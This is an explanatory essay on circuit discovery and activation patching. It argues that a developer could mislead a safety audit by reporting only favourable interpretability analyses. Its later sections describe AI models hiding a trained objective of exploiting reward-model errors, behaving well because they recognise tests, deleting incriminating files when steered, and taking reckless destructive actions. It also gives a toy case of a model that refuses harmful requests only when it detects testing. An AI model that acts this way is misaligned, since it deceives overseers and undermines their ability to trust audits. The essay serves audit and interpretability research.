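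Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks that changed the wording, difficulty or subject matter, extracted a circuit for each variant and tested 136 pairs of circuits in three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs, only one did, and in seven, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A provider could extract a circuit using only first-object questions and truthfully report its high score, and readers might assume that it explained how the model handles the whole list.

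The total of 93 pairs with at least one failure probably overstates the number of distinct mechanisms, because when only one circuit transfers, its mechanism may include the other's. Rai and colleagues consider the seven pairs that failed in both directions their strongest evidence. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect one task. When they counted failures, the researchers allowed for chance variation in the test examples but not for variation between repeated searches for the same circuit, so some failures could come from an unlucky search.

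These results are consistent with the Pythia study on the kind of task the two studies share. One of the four tasks, sequence completion, closely resembles the copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. Structural overlap was also a poor guide to whether circuits are interchangeable, as in the Pythia study. The median overlap was 54 percent for pairs that transferred both ways and 55 percent for pairs that transferred only one way.

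Rai and colleagues grouped examples by which edges mattered for each one, then extracted a circuit for each group to separate mechanisms that averaging would merge. This largely separated the two variants in all seven of the strongest cases. For the other pairs, the circuits weren't consistently better separated than circuits from random groups. The method can suggest where a model might use different mechanisms, but failing to find distinct groups doesn't prove that the model uses only one.

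Differences between circuits are more likely to matter if the model's behaviour differs too. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied addition in Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google. Sun sorted the problems into 64 types by how many digits each number had, and ranked the model's edges by importance for each type. The rankings formed about five groups. For instance, problems with a longer first number were in a different group from problems with a longer second number. The model's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percent between two types that had the same lengths in opposite order, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum.

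This suggests that the model has no single general method for addition, and that a circuit from one group of problems could give a false impression of how well the model handles the others. But the number of groups depends on how similar two rankings have to be to count as the same. With a looser threshold, Sun found only one group. The study also doesn't show that the different circuits caused the differences in accuracy.

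### Variation between runs

Some of the differences between circuits come from the search itself. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined this in a family of popular search methods that includes EAP-IG. These methods use gradients to estimate how much each edge matters, which is much faster than patching every edge. The quantity they estimate for an edge e is

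S(e, x, x′) = output on x with e's activation taken from x′ − output on x

where x is the original prompt and x′ is its corrupted version. A search averages these scores over many prompts and keeps the edges with the highest averages. This last step can turn small fluctuations into structural differences. If the cutoff is 0.10, an edge that scores 0.101 on one sample of prompts and 0.099 on another will appear in one circuit and not the other.

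For three tasks in GPT-2 and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers redrew the sample of prompts 100 times, paraphrased the prompts, and changed the corruption and the search settings. The circuits changed considerably under nearly all of these variations. When the researchers computed the exact scores for one task in GPT-2, the same edge's importance still varied widely from prompt to prompt, so the approximation wasn't the only cause.

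That variation could arise because the scores are noisy measurements of one mechanism, or because the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, as Rai and colleagues suspect. Either could produce unstable circuits, so the variance study can't establish which is more common. It does show that a provider could rerun a search on slightly different data until it returned a convenient circuit, much as a provider can rerun a counterfactual algorithm with new seeds.

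A provider could also get more stable results by describing the circuit in less detail. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent within a task, but removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy by about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent. A circuit that appears in every run may therefore consist of components the model needs for almost everything, so its stability doesn't show that it explains the task being studied.

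### Choosing the most faithful circuit

When a search returns several circuits, the one with the highest faithfulness score is not always the one that best reproduces the model's answers. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size from four search methods on four language-model tasks. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often on new prompts.

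Geng and colleagues argue that this happens partly because corrupting everything outside a circuit also changes the signals that reach the components inside it. A circuit can then score well because it handles the altered signals, rather than because it reflects how the model normally works. The researchers selected 100 persistent cases in which the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness. When they restored some of the original signals, the better circuit scored higher in 96 of those cases.

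Some disagreement between the two measures is to be expected, because faithfulness here compares all the output probabilities, while the other measure only counts matching answers. Many of the mistakes may also be minor. In a separate test, the researchers altered previously published circuits for the same four tasks and compared the altered versions with each other. Choosing by faithfulness meant picking the worse circuit in 4.4 to 7.8 percent of pairs. In those pairs, the chosen circuit's agreement with the model was lower by an average of about one to four percentage points. Both measures also involve corrupting the rest of the network, so even the circuit that scores best on both may not be the one the model normally uses.

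## How does the choice of corrupted input change the circuit that is found?

Activation patching compares a model's behaviour on two inputs, so the circuit it finds depends on how those inputs differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". If researchers change the prompt to "The Louvre is in", patching finds the components that handle the landmark. If they translate the prompt into Italian instead, patching finds the components that store the language and may miss those that recall where the Colosseum is. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" finds the components that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls.

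The clean and corrupted inputs define the contrast to be explained, which is why the model behaves as it does on one input rather than the other. Many of the circuits in the previous section were competing explanations of the same contrast. Changing the corrupted input changes the contrast, so the circuits found can differ even if every search works perfectly.

### What a patching experiment measures

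Let x be the clean input, x′ the corrupted input and M a number that summarises the model's output. A common choice for M is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measure the effect of patching a component k as

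effect of k = (M(x′ with k's activation from x) − M(x′)) / (M(x) − M(x′))

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean output. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, score a whole circuit C in much the same way:

faithfulness of C = (M_C(x) − M(x′)) / (M(x) − M(x′))

Here M_C(x) is the output when the circuit processes x and everything outside it keeps its activations from x′.

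Both formulas assign zero to a component that behaves the same way on both inputs, however much the model relies on it, because patching the component replaces its output with an identical one. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that recognise a political leader or establish that the answer should be a country.

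Features that the inputs share can still affect the result as background conditions. Suppose a model multiplies an applicant's income by 1 if they have a job and by 0 if they don't. If two applicants with different incomes both have jobs, the experiment attributes the whole difference in output to income. If neither has a job, the output is 0 for both, so the experiment finds no effect of income.

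### A toy model with three correct answers

As an illustration, take an invented lending model that computes

score = 2·income + 3·group

The clean applicant has an income of 1 and belongs to group 1, so the model gives a score of 5. The circuit {income} keeps the income term at its clean value and takes the group term from the corrupted input.

| What the corruption changes | Corrupted input (income, group) | Full model's score on it | Circuit's score | Faithfulness of {income} |
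|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | (0, 1) | 3 | 5 | (5 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 100% |
| Group only | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (2 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 0% |
| Both | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | (2 − 0) / (5 − 0) = 40% |

All three measurements are correct. The first means that income accounts for the whole difference between this applicant and a poorer one from the same group. But a reader who learned only that {income} was 100 percent faithful could easily conclude that the model ignores group, even though group has the larger weight.

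The choice of corrupted input also determines which circuit a search returns. A search for the smallest fully faithful circuit would return {income} if the corruption changed only income, {group} if it changed only group, and both terms if it changed both.

### The direction of the patch

After choosing the two inputs, researchers still have to choose which way to copy activations between them. They can copy corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) to test whether a component is necessary, or copy clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) to test whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two methods can find different components. In their example, components A and B feed into C, which determines the output. A and B are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one.

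| How C combines its inputs | Noising A (A = 0, B = 1) | Denoising A (A = 1, B = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C drops to 0, so A looks important | C stays at 0, so A looks unimportant |
| C = A OR B | C stays at 1, so A looks unimportant | C rises to 1, so A looks important |

The same holds for B. Noising one component at a time therefore finds all three components of the AND circuit but only C in the OR circuit, and denoising does the reverse.

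This makes a null result hard to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, describes inserting activations from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a run about the Colosseum, and concludes that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information was elsewhere. But in the AND circuit, denoising A alone changes nothing, even though A carries information the model needs.

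Language models contain something like OR gates. In indirect object identification, the task in which GPT-2 chooses between the names Anna and Tom, attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. If researchers disable one, a backup head partly takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution, so the original component looked less than a third as important as it was.

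*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different methods identify the backup heads for this task. It scored each method by the probability that it ranks a real backup above another head, where 0.5 is chance. Disabling heads one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on what replaced their activations. A method that takes combinations of heads into account scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

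### Which words to change

The table shows several ways to corrupt the prompt "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to", with examples adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| After Anna and Tom had lunch, Anna handed… | The right answer and its position | The name of the recipient and where it appears |
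| After Tom and Anna had lunch, Anna handed… | The right answer but not its position | The name of the recipient only |
| After Anna and Tom had lunch, Sue handed… | No name appears twice | How the model notices a repeated name |
| After Kim and Lee had lunch, Sue handed… | All the names | All the components that handle the names |

Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of corrupted input affects which attention heads a search detects, even when the model and task stay the same. They missed most of the three main name mover heads when they corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name. Almost every variant of their method found all three when they instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause.

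*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) observes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". It corrupts multiple-choice questions in two ways, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content. A single corruption that changed both couldn't separate the components that handle the symbol from those that handle the content.

### Zeros, averages and noise

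A corruption doesn't have to be another prompt. Researchers use four main kinds of replacement:

- Resampling takes the activation from a run on another prompt, as in the examples so far.
- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts.
- Gaussian noise corruption adds random numbers to the model's internal representation of key words, then runs the model on the result.

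Each replacement compares the component's original output with something different. Zero ablation compares it with no output at all, so it also removes information that two similar prompts would share. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, so this baseline is arbitrary.

The result of mean ablation depends on which reference sample researchers average over. Suppose the applicants in a reference sample for the toy lending model have an average income of 0.5, and half of them belong to group 1. Replacing both terms with their averages gives a score of 2.5, while the circuit {income} gives 3.5, so its faithfulness is 1 / 2.5, or 40 percent. If nine in ten applicants belong to group 1 instead, the two scores become 3.7 and 4.7, and faithfulness rises to 1 / 1.3, or about 77 percent. The group term looks less important only because its average is now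 closer to the clean applicant's value.

Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noise with token replacement, a form of resampling that swaps key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". They tested both on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. An earlier study that used noise had concluded that the model recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. With noise, Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak there, around layer 16. It was two to five times higher than the peak with token replacement, which hardly stood out.

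The two methods also found different heads in the sentence-completion task about names. With probability as the measure, token replacement found three of the four heads that guide the name movers and neither of the two that detect a repeated name. Noise found two of the heads that guide the name movers and one that detects a repeated name.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the names switched, but noise split the attention almost evenly between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers brought back all of the model's preference for the right name after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim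 that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave sharper peaks than noise.

### How to measure the output

The choice of corrupted input and metric can also change where a behaviour appears to be located. The names of landmarks and people often span several tokens, the words or word fragments a model processes. With token replacement, Zhang and Nanda found that patching the last token of the name had 4.33 times the effect of patching the middle tokens when they measured the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, which means the middle tokens had the larger effect on the logit difference.

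Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Restoring such a component should make the right answer less likely, but in the task about names, token replacement had already reduced that answer's probability to 0.03 on average, which left little room for a further drop. Only one of the two known heads of this kind showed up when effects were measured by probability, whereas both showed up with the logit difference.

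Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend the logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most. However, it can make a patch that only damages the model look like an improvement, because a model run on corrupted input usually favours the wrong answer strongly, and the damage can lower that answer's score. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several measures, which takes little extra computation once the model has run.

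### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how these choices affect the scores of published circuits. They use "ablation" for any replacement meant to remove a component's influence, including resampling, and describe an ablation by six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads or single neurons
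- whether to replace a component's whole output, one connection or a full path from input to output
- which replacement value to use
- whether to replace activations at every position in the prompt or only at some
- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to patch the circuit itself or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

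In its original evaluation, the best-known circuit for the task about names recovered 87 percent of GPT-2's logit difference. That evaluation replaced whole components with averages at the positions outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the score rose substantially. Using resampling or replacing activations at every position lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favored the right name by a larger logit margin than the full model did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit. The combination closest to the published claim, with individual connections and specific positions, had a median well above 100 percent.

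Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 10 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 8 and 2. Averaging across prompts before dividing gives 5 / 5.5, or 91 percent. Dividing first gives 80 and 200 percent, which average 140 percent. The original study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided first.

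A corrupted prompt can also add information. Another published circuit covers a task in which Pythia-2.8B names which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing the whole model's activations with averages left its accuracy at about 33 percent, the same as guessing. Resampling from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduced the accuracy of both the whole model and the circuit to 0 percent, because the replacement activations carried information about the wrong sport. This doesn't refute the study that published the circuit, which only tried to find where the model recalls the fact.

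These results show that one circuit can get very different scores, but not that researchers would have found a different circuit. Miller and colleagues tested whether the circuit itself changes, using a tiny transformer that other researchers had built from a known program. At each position, the transformer calculates the share of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. A circuit can leave this connection out under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy, but needs it under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

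Researchers had previously compared the results of three search methods with the circuit that zero ablation requires, although all three methods used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues tested versions of the methods that score individual connections, and compared the results with the circuit that resampling requires. All three recovered it perfectly. They concluded that "the ablation partly determines the task". For the task about names, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only the choice between names.

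This is the clearest evidence that the correct circuit depends partly on the corruption, because the researchers knew exactly how the model worked. But the model was simple, so the result is limited evidence about large models, where a different corruption may also disrupt the model in unexpected ways.

### What newer work confirms and revises

Geng and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the replacement value can change which circuit looks best. They repeated their comparison of altered circuits, changing only the replacement value used in the faithfulness score and keeping the same separate test of the circuits' behaviour. On a task that requires the model to complete a later year, faithfulness favoured the circuit that did worse on the separate test in 4.4 percent of pairs with resampling and 53.4 percent with zero ablation. In those zero-ablation pairs, the favoured circuit did worse by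 an average of 25.5 percentage points.

Zero ablation wasn't always the least reliable method. Geng and colleagues compared the published circuit for the task about names with altered versions of it. The worse circuit got the higher faithfulness score in 33.9 percent of pairs when the replacement values were averages, 4.4 percent when they were resampled and 3.9 percent when they were zeros. The separate test of which circuit was worse also used resampling, which probably gave the resampling scores an advantage. The study therefore shows that the choice of replacement value can reverse a ranking, but it is weaker evidence that resampling gives the correct ranking.

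*Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function. It found them by replacing activations outside the circuit with activations from corrupted prompts. When it tested the same circuits with average activations instead, the circuits for two models fell to zero accuracy, while one for a third model still reached 92 percent. The circuits that worked under several kinds of replacement generally included most of the network.

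Other studies found that the replacement hardly mattered. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to give answers one higher than the true sum. Disabling certain heads made it return to ordinary addition, whether the researchers replaced the heads' activations with zeros, averages or activations chosen for each problem. Li and Subramani, whose circuits of whole components were stable but not specific to their task, reached the same conclusions with zeros as with averages.

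These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the type of replacement may matter more when researchers replace more of the network. The studies that found agreement disabled selected components and left the rest of the network running normally. A faithfulness test replaces nearly everything outside a small circuit, so most of the network runs on artificial values. *Circuit Condensation* reports a pattern consistent with greater sensitivity to the type of replacement when more connections are replaced. If this explanation is right, claims that a component is necessary should usually depend less on the type of replacement than claims that a small circuit is sufficient. Nobody has tested this directly across the studies.

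Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness on individual prompts occasionally reached tens of thousands of percent. The formula for faithfulness divides by the difference between the full model's clean and corrupted outputs, so a small error can produce a huge score when the corruption barely changes the output. Wu and colleagues found that very poor scores often came from this definition rather than from a defective circuit.

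Researchers still disagree about which replacement is best. Zhang and Nanda prefer token replacement because it gives the model realistic inputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses averages and argues that they produce much more complete circuits than patching between prompts. It acknowledges that averages can put the model in an unnatural state. Both arguments can be right. Two closely matched prompts isolate one difference, and a circuit that explains only that difference will leave out much of what the model needs to complete either prompt.

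### Two questions, two correct circuits

Philosophers and psychologists noticed long ago that explanations depend on a contrast. The psychologist Hilton argued that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than" (quoted in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, 2026). The philosopher Lipton held that explaining why P happened rather than Q requires finding a causal difference between them (summarised in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*).

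"Why P rather than Q?" and "why P rather than R?" are therefore different questions. In the toy lending model, income explains why the applicant scored 5 rather than the 3 of a poorer applicant from the same group, and group explains why she scored 5 rather than the 2 of an equally rich applicant from the other group. The circuits {income} and {group} are both correct, even though they have no components in common. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, build this idea into a formal logic in which an explanation has to compare the causes of both outcomes.

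Patching suits contrastive questions because it changes one part of the model and checks whether this accounts for the difference in output. But it compares two runs that both happened. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a distinction between asking "why P rather than Q?" about one case and asking "why P but Q?" about two. A patching experiment addresses the second kind of question, such as why the model answers "Paris" to one prompt but "Rome" to another. Readers may take the result as an answer to a broader question, such as how the model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The experiment can't show this if both prompts rely on the same components for recalling locations.

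The mistake is to leave the contrast out of the claim. Income accounts for the difference between these two applicants, but it is false to say that income accounts for the model's decisions. Readers can't correct this without knowing what the corrupted input was.

A circuit is useful because it leaves out most of the network, and researchers need a contrast to decide what to leave out. This holds even if the model has a single mechanism and different contrasts only reveal different parts of it, as is true of the toy model, whose formula can be used to answer every question about its scores. Knowing the tiny transformer's entire program didn't settle whether its connection for position belonged in the circuit.

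### What makes a contrast apt?

Some corruptions are unsuitable whatever the research question. Noise that disrupts the model can make components look important for the wrong reasons. A corruption that barely changes the output makes faithfulness scores unstable. If a corruption changes both income and group, it can't support a claim about income alone.

Many contrasts pass these checks, and no technical rule picks the best. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) makes a similar point about formal knowledge bases, where no contrastive explanation is best in general, though one can be preferred under a stated criterion. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when exploring what each component does and a wide range of changes when checking a finished circuit.

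Researchers who change every input still have to decide how far to change each one, so changing everything is not a neutral default. In the toy model, changing income and group from 1 to 0 gave {income} a faithfulness of 40 percent. If income had dropped only to 0.5 and group still to 0, the same circuit would have scored 25 percent.

Realism and precision can also conflict. If postcode is correlated with group in a lender's data, changing only the group in an application may describe a kind of applicant who rarely occurs. Changing the postcode as well makes the application more realistic, but the experiment can no longer separate the effect of group from the effect of postcode.

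Whether a contrast is apt depends partly on what the audit is for. An auditor who wants to know whether the lending model discriminates needs a contrast that changes the applicant's group, so a perfect score for {income} on applicants from the same group would be irrelevant. An auditor who wants to know whether the model responds sensibly to income needs the contrast within one group. The two auditors would be justified in ranking these experiments in opposite orders.

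Using standard corrupted inputs makes results comparable, but the circuit found still depends on which input was chosen. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark that assigns a fixed corrupted input to each prompt, so that every search method is used to explain the same difference. This prevents researchers from choosing an input that favours their own method, but the assigned input may not suit someone with a different question.

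An auditor looking for unknown problems can't know in advance which contrast to use. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends using several sets of prompts and tracking how the results vary. This helps only if at least one set varies the feature that matters. If an auditor tested the toy model with a thousand different incomes but every applicant belonged to group 1, {income} would be 100 percent faithful each time.

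## Could a safety audit be misled by a favourable choice of circuit evidence?

Suppose a developer wants to release a language model, and an auditor asks whether the model will behave as well in real use as it did in testing. The developer submits a circuit that supports a reassuring answer. Every measurement in the submission is correct, but the developer also found circuits that would have raised doubts, and left them out. This would mislead the auditor only if four things are true:

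- Auditors give weight to evidence about a model's internals that comes from its developer.
- Many different analyses of the same behaviour would pass an expert review.
- Some of those analyses disagree about something that matters for safety.
- The auditor sees only the analyses that the developer reports.

Researchers have shown most convincingly that many analyses would pass review, and least convincingly that those analyses disagree about safety.

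### What developers use internal evidence for

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, describes a practice audit of a model with a deliberate defect. The researchers trained the model to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, which are AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. They invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the model about these mistakes and trained it to exploit most of them and hide its reasons. Four teams who didn't know about the defect then investigated the model, and three found it.

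The most successful team needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into units that people can interpret more easily. These units are called features, though they differ from input features such as income. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well.

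The sparse autoencoder was more useful for explaining why the model had put chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data with that recipe returned only other recipes. Some of the features active while the model wrote it were about reward models' mistakes, and switching these on and off showed that they had caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic concluded that the work didn't yet show whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

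Later that year, Anthropic used similar tools in what it believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's public report on the model, describes the audit. The researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios with an opportunity to misbehave, for instance by deleting incriminating files. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80 percent of cases it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. It may have behaved well only because it recognised the test, so the results don't establish how it would behave in real use.

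To find out, the researchers used steering, which means pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. They had to choose a direction that would push the activations away from whatever represented being tested. They computed four candidates, each by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another.

| Contrast | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
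| Fictional or real | Introduces a fictional scenario | Introduces a real scenario |
| Hypothetical or current | Introduces a hypothetical situation | Introduces the current situation |
| Testing or conversation | Describes an AI in a simulated conversation that tests it | Describes an AI in a conversation with a user |
| Testing or nothing | Describes an AI under test, then gives a greeting | Gives only the greeting |

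Ten more directions came from sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model much less likely to remark that it was being tested. For most directions, it took misaligned actions in at most 5 percent of scenarios, and for some it took none. The highest rate was 8 to 9 percent. Steering against ten random features produced no misaligned actions, which suggests that the increase didn't come just from disturbing the model. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Even the highest rate was below that of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, which was about 11 percent.

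None of this evidence was a circuit. Anthropic wrote that it didn't yet understand the mechanism and that circuit-finding methods might help to explain it. The argument about circuits is therefore partly about future audits, but auditors already make a similar choice when they pick a contrast for steering. Anthropic noted that the "testing or conversation" pair didn't quite fit the scenarios, because the model was receiving an automated message rather than talking to a user. Even so, steering against the direction from that pair led the model to delete incriminating files in a scenario where it had previously refused.

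Anthropic has continued to use internal evidence in its later system cards. It used this evidence to investigate cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 had deceived people by omitting information, and it reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that they were transgressive. That finding reflects badly on the model, so Anthropic doesn't publish only favourable internal evidence.

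These results also contribute to the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. One supporting claim relies on Anthropic's alignment assessment, which includes the interpretability work. Others rely on experience with earlier models and on how Anthropic trained the current ones. A misleading interpretability analysis would therefore weaken only the first of these claims.

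### Behavioural tests carry more weight

There is good evidence that audits depend more on what models do than on circuit evidence, so someone could object that a favourable circuit wouldn't change an auditor's mind. In its 2025 account of the practice audit, Anthropic wrote that safety testing consists primarily of checking whether AI systems ever appear to behave badly. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) similarly observed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers generally train, evaluate and monitor models with techniques that don't require understanding their internals.

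Models' behaviour has also changed a developer's overall risk assessment. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed this to greater uncertainty after its models behaved badly during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the estimate at "low". It would probably be hard for evidence from a reassuring circuit to outweigh incidents like these.

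Internal evidence matters most when behavioural results are ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios, but this result alone couldn't show how much of its good behaviour was due to recognising that it was being tested. A selective analysis of the model's internals could have persuaded an auditor that the tests were a good guide to how it would behave in real use, without changing any test results.

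This ambiguity may become more common. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, although this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect internal analysis to remain indispensable in the near term because it can reveal failures that behavioural tests miss. But they warn against treating it as sufficient evidence, and note that current internal tools haven't clearly improved the performance of automated auditing agents. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that interpretability could eventually help companies meet their duty to evaluate models under the EU's AI Act and help governments check regulatory compliance, which would give auditors more reason to rely on it.

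### Seventy-two analyses of one behaviour

A developer who wants to explain why a model refuses a harmful request could reasonably consider:

- three corrupted prompts, such as a harmless request, a different harmful request and the same request in another setting
- three replacement values: activations from the corrupted prompt, averages over many corrupted prompts, or zeros
- two directions of patching: corrupted activations into the clean run, or the reverse
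- two measures of the output: the probability of a refusal, or the logit difference
- two levels of detail: whole attention heads and MLP blocks, or individual connections.

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 possible analyses. Some are duplicates, because an activation of zero is the same whichever corrupted prompt the developer chose. The 24 analyses that use zeros therefore reduce to eight, which leaves 56. A strict reviewer might also reject the probability measure, since Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, and that would leave 28. If the developer could run each of these on five samples of prompts, there would be 140.

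A reviewer would have trouble narrowing the choice much further by appealing to standard practice, because the published studies that Miller and colleagues compared all made different choices.

Suppose each analysis has a 10 percent chance of making the model look benign when a full investigation wouldn't. If a developer tries 20 analyses and the results are independent, the chance that at least one looks benign is

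1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88 percent. The developer could then report that one and leave out the rest.

Real results wouldn't be independent, because the analyses would examine the same model and use many of the same prompts. If a component had a very large effect on the model's refusals, most of the analyses would probably find it. If all 20 analyses always agreed, the developer's chance would stay at 10 percent. If they were equivalent to five independent attempts, it would be 41 percent. So 88 percent is probably too high for a developer who tries analyses at random.

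A developer who knows which component is troublesome can deliberately choose a corrupted prompt that leaves that component's activation unchanged. This hides the component's role, just as comparing two applicants from the same group hid the role of group in the toy lending model.

Developers have similar freedom in choosing how strongly to steer a model. Anthropic tuned its steering strengths ad hoc, aiming for the largest visible effect that didn't seriously degrade the model's output. That made it more likely to find bad behaviour, but it also noted that steering too weakly has almost no effect on behaviour. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could therefore steer weakly and truthfully report that nothing had changed.

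Outside researchers have suggested other reasonable choices. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua, who has worked on models that behave differently during tests, notes that Anthropic steered only the middle layer of Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks steering several well-chosen layers could have stopped the model from remarking on tests altogether. A reader suggested a more precise contrast that pairs real user requests with artificial tests that closely resemble them. Hua thought this was worth trying in future, but guessed that the open-weight models of the time couldn't yet detect such subtle differences.

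An analysis can also pass review and later turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of small networks trained on group operations, a type of problem from abstract algebra. One study explained what the networks had learned, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. These explanations could coexist without anyone cherry-picking, and a developer who had published either of the first two could have defended it in good faith.

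### When the choice would change a safety conclusion

Many of these differences between circuits may be harmless, as they seemed to be in the Pythia models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied. An auditor who saw only one of those circuits would have missed little. Rai and colleagues did find a few pairs of circuits that seemed to reflect separate mechanisms. But these studies covered tasks such as copying and addition, so they don't show how often circuits give conflicting explanations of behaviours such as deception or refusing harmful requests.

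To see how such a disagreement could arise, suppose a model refuses a request only if one component detects that the request is harmful and another detects that the model is being tested. The clean prompt is a harmful request made during a test, and the model refuses it.

| Corrupted prompt | The model's response | What patching finds |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless request in a test | Answers | The component that detects harm |
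| The same harmful request in real use | Answers | The component that detects tests |

Both analyses are correct, and the model's response changes completely in each. A developer who reported only the first could truthfully say that the circuit explains why, in tests, the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. An auditor might then approve a model that helps with harmful requests once it is deployed.

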